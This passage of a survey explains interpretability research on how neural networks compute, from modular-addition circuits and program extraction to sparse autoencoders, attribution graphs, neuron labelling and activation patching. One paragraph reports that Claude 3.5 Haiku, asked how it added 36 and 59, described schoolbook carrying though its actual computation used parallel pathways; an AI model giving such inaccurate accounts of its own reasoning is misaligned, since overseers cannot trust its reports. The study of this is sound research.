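Later work has overturned part of the contrast between clock and pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two networks from the original study, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. They grouped the MLP units by frequency and examined each unit's total input before its ReLU. At this point a clock should place every input on a ring, because it has already computed the angle of a + b, but both networks had the filled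 disc of the pizza. The two designs also gave nearly the same result across hundreds of newly trained networks, and the researchers conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

This changes where the multiplication happens but leaves the circles, the five frequencies and the ablation results intact. The two networks also still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the right answer's score varies for reasons other than the distance between a and b. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, a difference that a shared disc does not explain by itself.

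McCracken and colleagues propose a broader unification based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the groups overlap at the right answer. The networks only approximate the theorem because a prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by. At this level of abstraction, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, but someone who wants to edit the weights still needs to know which one the network uses.

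If the network adds the embeddings before the MLP, the MLP has to do the multiplying. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original analysis never explained how it does so. He et al. explain this for their own networks, trained with p = 23. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and a ReLU has a symmetric component, |x|/2, that can play the same role as a square. To test this, they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but with x or x³, which have no symmetric component, it fell to about 4%, roughly chance for 23 possible answers.

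Each unit adds the wanted wave to the scores, along with two unwanted waves that depend on its phase (where its own wave starts). When a frequency has many units with evenly spread phases, the unwanted waves cancel out. Even so, He and colleagues prove that an idealised network of this kind, using squares and all the frequencies, also raises the scores of 2a and 2b. For 3 + 4 with p = 23, the right answer, 7, scores 10.5, while 6 and 8 score 4.75 and all other answers score −1 (in arbitrary units). A clock would have no such runners-up, so the better description predicts the network's runners-up as well as its answers.

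### Programs recovered automatically

This took experts years of work on a single task. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the process for recurrent networks. For each of 62 tasks, they searched for a small network that solved it perfectly, then simplified its weights. Their method, MIPS, groups the network's state vectors into clusters, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that connect one state to the next.

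For binary addition, the states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, the current output digit and the carry. The recovered formula sets the carry to 1 when at least two of three bits (the two input digits and the previous carry) are 1. This is the rule of the three-input unit from the first section. The complete Python program performs ordinary column addition in binary.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It failed when noise put wrong entries in the table of states and when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as networks did when finding the most frequent number in a list. MIPS recovered a running sum modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

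*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations match the parts of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and combining what they contain. Huang and colleagues first translate the whole network into a RASP program. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps behave linearly. They then delete every line whose removal hardly changes the output, and replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations where they can. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program counts how often each character appears and outputs the one with the highest count.

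They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which at least one network still worked at the longer lengths. It failed on the three tasks where no network did. Among formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), it succeeded on 9 of the 14 that networks could handle at longer lengths and on none of the other three.

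Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs. The five failed extractions among the formal languages make this less certain, since a failure may mean either that no short program exists or that the method missed it. They also counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a recovered program can disagree with its network on up to 10% of them.

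### Why this case was readable

Small size alone does not explain the success with modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had about 226,000 weights, going by its published dimensions. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on other algorithmic tasks. Its creators do not think the field is close to fully understanding them.

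Modular addition had other advantages. It had only 12,769 inputs, so researchers could check every claim on all of them, which is impossible for a language model. The network performed only one task, and weight decay removed most of what it had memorised. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks and must also store a vast number of facts.

Researchers also knew which mathematics to try. Waves are the natural way to describe addition on a circle, and the weights looked simple once Nanda and colleagues expressed them as waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, a task for which ordinary waves are the wrong mathematics. The transformer's weights contain nearly every frequency when expressed as ordinary waves, and earlier findings of this kind had suggested that networks multiply in a less interpretable way than they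 add.

The network was turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, raising 2 to the exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying 4 by 3 then means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so exponent 5 gives the same result as exponent 1, which is 2. When the paper's analysis arranged the numbers by exponent, the weights again showed a few clean frequencies. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows of a comparable arrangement that would make the weights simple. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team has since moved away from complete reverse-engineering and now judges its methods by how well they do on practical safety problems in current models.

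## Finding rules inside language models

Researchers who study language models have no known mathematics to guide them, so they usually start by finding parts of the model that respond to something a person can name, and then study how those parts affect one another. The obvious parts to try are the individual units of the MLP blocks, usually called neurons.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

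Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

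Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way if their activations can be negative. Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to the two activations, B adds (−0.5, 0.87) and C adds (−0.5, −0.87). These pairs are three arrows of equal length, 120° apart. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1, and the checks for B and C give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. If A and B are both present, their checks each give about 0.5, and the check for C is 0 after the ReLU. If all three are present, they cancel out and every check gives 0.

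The arrangement works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of text. A passage about Canadian cities, for example, is rarely also about knitting. But the arrangement makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron's activation rises for A and falls for both B and C, so a drop alone doesn't show whether B or C caused it.

### Features and their labels

If a concept is a direction that runs across many neurons, a second network can try to recover it. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as

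x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in x, which is zero or above. The dictionary usually contains many more features than x has numbers. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to x, and penalizes using many features at once, so only a few f values are above zero for any one input. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would find the three arrows and give A a strength of 1 when only A is present.

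Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder's features come without names. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract a large number of features from a one-layer transformer, and found many of them easy to interpret. To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, find the passages that activate the feature most, and look for what they have in common. If these passages mention Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary, the label might be "Canadian city". They can also check which next words the feature makes more likely. A language model can write the labels too, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found people's labels more reliable.

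Some features are much easier to label than others. Ameisen and colleagues found that many features in early layers respond to a specific word and many in late layers promote one, while those in the middle are more abstract. Labels can leave things out. In a study of how a model recalls that Michael Jordan played basketball, one of the features they grouped under "Michael Jordan" was more active on the word "synergy". Researchers can score labels, but scoring does not fix the problem that people wrote them after looking at a small selection of passages.

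*Methodological disaster zone*, by Chris Potts of Stanford University, also criticizes sparse autoencoders. It repeats the complaints that training them is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for detecting and controlling concepts in language models.

### Rules for attention heads

Even a perfect label tells us only what a feature responds to, not how the model computes it from earlier features. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes this computation for attention heads using rules about patterns in the text.

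At each position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to every position so far, including the current one. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads from those positions. Friedman and colleagues use one sparse autoencoder for the head's inputs and another for its output. They then describe the head with two kinds of score:

- The **value score** of an input feature k is the amount by which k raises or lowers a chosen output feature when the head attends to it. With d for the direction of k, u for the output feature and W_V for the weights that determine what the head reads, it equals dᵀW_Vᵀu.
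- The **attention score** of two input features, q and k, is how strongly a current token with feature q draws the head's attention to a token with feature k. It equals d_qᵀW_QᵀW_Kd_k, where W_Q and W_K are the weights that determine where the head looks.

The head calculates the attention on a position by adding up the attention scores of the features active there and at the current position, multiplied by the features' strengths. It then exponentiates the total and divides by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. If each position has one active feature with strength 1, the output feature's activation is the sum of attention × value score over all positions, with negative totals set to zero.

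Suppose the output feature makes "English" more likely as the next word, and the current word is "speaks". In this example, which uses invented scores, "Vancouver" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, while "Montreal" has an attention score of 3 and a value score of −1. Both scores are 0 for four other words in the text, including "speaks".

| City names in the text | Attention on Vancouver | Attention on Montreal | Total | Output feature |
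|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.649 | none | 0.649 | active |
| Vancouver, Montreal | 0.235 | 0.638 | −0.403 | inactive |
| Vancouver three times, Montreal once | 0.479 | 0.434 | 0.045 | barely active |

The first row is a skip-gram rule, "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", which promotes an output when one thing appears anywhere before another. The second row adds an absence rule, "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English", which suppresses the output. Montreal lowers the total and also reduces the attention on Vancouver, because the attention weights must sum to 1. Even with a value score of 0, Montreal would cut the activation from 0.649 to 0.235. In the third row, the two opposing rules together produce a counting rule. With these scores, one Montreal cancels about 2.7 Vancouvers, so it takes at least three Vancouvers to outweigh it.

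Checking every pair of features would take too long, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating, on a small amount of text, how much each pair affects the output feature. The top pairs, joined with "or", form the description.

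### What the rules captured in GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They trained an autoencoder on the output of each head and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the 100 passages on which it was most active and 100 random passages on which it was inactive. They used half of these passages to choose rules and the other half to test whether the rules could distinguish passages on which the feature was active from those on which it was inactive.

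For most features, around 100 skip-gram rules gave a good description. Some needed far fewer. For example, one feature in the first layer was active in passages such as "If that's his attitude, then", and the single rule "[If] ... [then]" accounted for most of its behaviour. Ranking pairs by estimated effect rather than by weights found more of the active passages with fewer rules, but produced more false positives.

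This test was fairly easy because it left out all passages on which a feature was only weakly active. A hundred rules joined by "or" is also a long description for one feature of one head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. NeuroLogic's long rules for digits have the same weakness.

The rules fitted worse in later layers and needed more terms. In the first layer, each input is a single token, so a rule can name actual words. In later layers, the inputs already contain the results of earlier layers, so a full description in words would have to include the earlier rules and also the MLP blocks, which this method does not describe. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the features the autoencoders found may be part of the reason for the worse fit.

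To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each output feature's strongest skip-gram rule and searched for a distractor, meaning an input feature that attracts more attention than the rule's own key word and has a negative value score. They give the share of output features with a distractor variously as over a quarter, over a third and a majority, and they found some even in the first layer. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active on those passages on average. When they added a distracting word to the start of passages one to four times, the activation of first-layer features fell further with each copy.

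One such feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "://" comes before "com". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who read the feature's top passages would see a list of web addresses and label the feature "end of a web address". None of the passages would contain "twitter", but they would also lack thousands of other words, so the reader would have no reason to notice that one. An absence rule affects passages where the feature is weak or inactive, and choosing the strongest examples leaves those passages out. To find the rule, a person would have to look at web addresses where the feature is inactive, or read the scores from the weights.

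Counting rules were rarer, and Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. The passages that activate it most are a poor guide here too, since a reader would see the word "games" but could easily miss that the number of times it appears matters.

The method assumes that a single feature at each position is responsible for the rule, and that the features which attract attention are also the ones that affect the output, but neither assumption always holds. For a feature like "the previous word is an adjective", position determines where the head attends, and meaning determines what information it takes from there. The rules also specify precisely when the output feature activates, but not what it represents. Researchers still have to look at examples to learn that it has something to do with English.

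### Attribution graphs

These rules describe one head at a time. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to follow a calculation from a model's input to its output. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

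The method replaces the neurons of the MLP blocks with features. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. In Anthropic's version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The resulting replacement model is easier to read than the original but behaves somewhat differently. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by including only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

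To study one prompt, researchers add the replacement's errors back as terms that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention weights at the values the original model used. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution, drawn as an arrow, equals the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers keep only the most influential features and arrows. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

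The exact match on one prompt comes from the error terms, so it is not evidence that the replacement computes its output the way the original does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features inside the original model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" contains parallel pathways. One pathway handles the last digits. Its features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activate features for a sum ending in 5. Another pathway estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

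The last-digit features work like entries in a table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs this step. Before its threshold is applied, a feature adds one amount for the first number to another for the second. Suppose this total is above zero for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four amounts in different pairs, so together they equal the first two totals combined, and at least one of them must also be above zero. So no feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers without also firing for some wrong sums.

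When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but it ended in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for the numbers' rough sizes disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway, as expected from the graph.

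The same features also work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found one of them active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The label "adds numbers ending in 6 and 9" therefore held up on text quite unlike the sums it was based on.

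Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The researchers traced the calculation again for this longer conversation and found the same parallel pathways. The model had learned to describe addition from human explanations in its training text, and had learned to add separately, by being trained to predict numbers correctly. Its account of carrying is stored knowledge of the kind described in the first section, and it describes a correct way to add but not the way the model added.

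This example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs often have a gap because the method freezes the attention weights, so they can show what information moved between words but not why it moved. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in French, the graph could not show a crucial step that seemed to work by changing which words the attention heads attended to. Rules such as those of Friedman and colleagues address this part of the calculation. Kamath and colleagues have also extended attribution graphs to cover attention.

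### Many partial rules, or a model built to be readable

Other language models also seem to add by combining rough methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in several models and found many that respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. Few could identify the right answer alone, but it usually gets support from the most neurons. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and Ameisen and colleagues consider their own results broadly consistent with it.

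For such a model, "it adds the two numbers" may have high fidelity but does not describe how the model computes the sum. Listing the heuristics is more useful for understanding its mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "6 plus 9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if it still had a rough estimate of the sum. But a bag of heuristics may have no description much shorter than the full list, whereas the clock algorithm fits in a few lines.

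One response is to train models so that their circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The remaining circuit implemented a skip-gram rule that researchers can follow through every weight. It used two neurons in an early layer. One detected quotation marks of either kind, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

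The circuits in these sparse transformers were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers of similar ability. But forcing more weights to zero made the models less capable, and sparse models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and models of that size are tiny by current standards. Like Leandro's logical networks, the approach mostly produces new readable models rather than explaining existing ones, although Gao and colleagues report early attempts to do that too.

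### Are most neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had turned to autoencoders and similar tools because of a mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, had helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. He now thinks most neurons have one recognisable function and researchers can study them directly.

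His argument began with InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the early examples. He now believes that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Those versions should have been the most confusing if a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated concepts.

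Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step was a reasonable extension of the last.

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project he had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He acknowledges that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For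 example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

In November, Goodfire published more systematic results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped the situations in which each neuron matters by which other neurons activate it and which use its output. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison.

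At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases, but an automatic description of when it activates does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some apparent polysemanticity may therefore come from labelling neurons only by the texts that activate them, which is also how researchers usually label autoencoder features.

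A large model can be hard to read even if its neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According to the post, Goodfire's test left out one expert that the model uses for every token, and including it raised the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The post also credits the research group Transluce with showing, a year earlier, that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. A circuit for one task can be small even if a typical prediction uses a great many neurons.

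*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to Cammarata's essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

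Potts's word "hunch" fits the essay better than the later experiments, which tested parts of the claim. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with more labels. Hilton's and Cammarata's percentages are rough estimates of different things, so they can both be right. Cammarata counts neurons whose job a person can name, but understanding how a model works also requires knowing how those neurons combine. In the addition example, labels such as "ends in 9" and "near 60" were useful because researchers could trace how a few groups of neurons produced 95. Even with a complete set of labels for the largest Gemma 3 model, researchers would still have to work out how about 286,000 neurons produce a single token.

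## Testing whether a description is what the network computes

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. The weakest check is to compare the description's outputs with the network's, and the strongest is to change a value inside the network and see whether the description predicts the new output.

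### From matching outputs to patching

Comparing outputs measures fidelity, but the single unit and the pair network from the first section give the same output on all eight binary inputs, so the comparison cannot show which of them checks pairs.

Ablation tests whether the network does worse without a part. Researchers must replace the part's output with some value, usually zero, its average or its value on an unrelated input, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers use it as a constant of about 10. Setting it to zero might badly damage the network's performance, while setting it to 10 would change almost nothing. Later layers depend on the constant, but the unit carries hardly any information about the input.

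A drop in performance after researchers remove part of a network does not show what that part computes, and the drop may differ on new inputs. The absence of a drop can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier findings that some normally idle components of language models take over when researchers remove another component.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another, carefully chosen input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. This is more informative than ablation because the answer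 changes in a specific way instead of just getting worse. But the component might hold "Eiffel Tower", "Paris" or "France", and any of these could produce the same change.

### Swapping a partial sum

An interchange intervention is the same operation, used to test a claim about what a part of the network holds. The claim has to predict the network's output after the swap.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Someone claims that it first computes a + b in a certain group of units and then adds c. On the base input 1, 2, 3 the network outputs 6. On the source input 4, 5, 7 the partial sum is 9. The researcher runs the network on the base input but copies the group's activations from the source run. If the claim is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, which is the correct sum for neither input. Other claims about the group lead to other predictions:

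| What the group holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the final total | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 |

The test can distinguish two descriptions only if they predict different outputs for the chosen inputs. With 4, 5, 6 as the source, "a + b" and "b + c" would both predict 12. With 2, 1, 7 as the source, the partial sum is 3 in both runs, so "a + b" and "nothing the network uses" would both predict 6.

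Even if the swap gives the predicted output for every pair tested, the group may not hold the sum a + b. It could hold a and b separately, with a later layer adding them, and the swap would still give 12. To detect this, the researcher could swap only some of the units. If that replaces a but not b, the output is 9.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general definition. It treats the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a mechanism for setting each one. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of network units and a map from the group's activations to the variable's values. The groups don't overlap, and units that correspond to no variable go into a leftover group.

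The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and translating always give the same result in either order. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions. Then, for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

The alignment is a separate requirement. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

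Because perfect agreement is rare, researchers report **interchange intervention accuracy**, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure equals fidelity.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that takes two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. In the source input, the first pair is a square and a triangle, which don't match. Copying the source's result for the first pair into the base run should change the answer to "true", because both results are now "no match". With three shapes there are 81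 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. They built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and confirmed by computer that it does so under all the interventions the definition covers.

A trained network may spread each value over many units, so swapping whole units may not isolate it. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) instead rotates the activations into new coordinates and swaps some of those. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. DAS found the pair-checking algorithm in a trained network even though it was not visible in the weights. However, because DAS searches for swaps that succeed, their success is weaker evidence than it would be at a location chosen in advance.

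### Scoring labels

A label such as "Canadian city" describes what activates a feature or neuron, so researchers score it differently. They give a language model the label and some new text, and ask it to predict how active the feature is on each token. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations. In a simpler version, the model only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

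A false positive is a token that fits the label but does not activate the feature, and a false negative is a token that activates the feature but does not fit the label. For example, the label "end of a web address" from the previous section gives false positives when "twitter" appears earlier in the text.

The mix of test passages can also make a label look better than it is. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and its label correctly predicts 95% of active tokens and 95% of inactive ones. In a million tokens, the predictions would flag 950 of the 1,000 active tokens and 49,950 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged tokens would be active. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens would still show 95% accuracy.

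Two labels can also score equally well but mean very different things. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". The labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well on such text, but only "doctor" would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor would help to tell the labels apart. These scores cover only what activates a feature, so researchers still need patching or ablation to learn what the feature does.

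### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how a successful patch can mislead. The network outputs its input, a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus the third. The first unit can't affect the output because its weight is 0. The second could, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

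A patch along a direction v, where v has length 1, changes the base activations h to

h + (v · h′ − v · h)v,

where h′ holds the source activations. Take a base input of 3, a source input of 5, and a v that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch changes the activations from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output is now 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, exactly as if the patch had transferred the input, although the working unit has not changed. Patching either of the first two units alone has no effect. The combined direction works because it uses a difference in a unit that nothing reads to switch on a unit that is normally silent.

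Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed some milk to", where the answer is "Mary". It does this using information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to the task, but DAS found a direction there that seemed to carry this information. Patching that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire MLP increased the preference by 8%. When they took out the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, patching removed only 13.5%. This MLP has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later layers, and a direction found by DAS can easily include some of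 them.

A direction that DAS found in the residual stream did much better. Its effect was 140.7%, and it was still 127.5% after a similar subtraction. Makelov and colleagues consider this direction faithful and do not reject patching in general.

Wu and colleagues disputed that the MLP result was an illusion. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued that such a description can still be useful for prediction and control. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, since rotating its hidden layer can make the misleading direction the working one. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

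*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that links two unrelated concepts. Suppose a language model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", and someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays exactly the same. But patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number can turn a difference in gender into a change of number. For example, patching from "the woman" into "the man next to the counter" can change "is" to "are", as if gender determined the verb. In this example, even the weakest test, running the unpatched model on ordinary text, exposes the mistake, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman".

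Real models have no such added neuron, but they do have directions that happen to separate inputs by some property. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS with linear maps found parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Looking for normally silent directions would not reliably catch them, because the steering direction can be one that the model uses all the time.

### Comparing a part with the whole

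*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a simple check, comparing the learned patch with one that copies the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch is not trained, so its effect comes from the network.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w give how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. To a first approximation, a patch along d has the effect (d · w)(d · Δ). For any set of perpendicular directions that spans the state, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. A patch along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole-state patch only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

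For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole-state patch has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of about −0.21. The larger effect does not mean the halfway direction isolates the concept better. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole-state patch has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues described.

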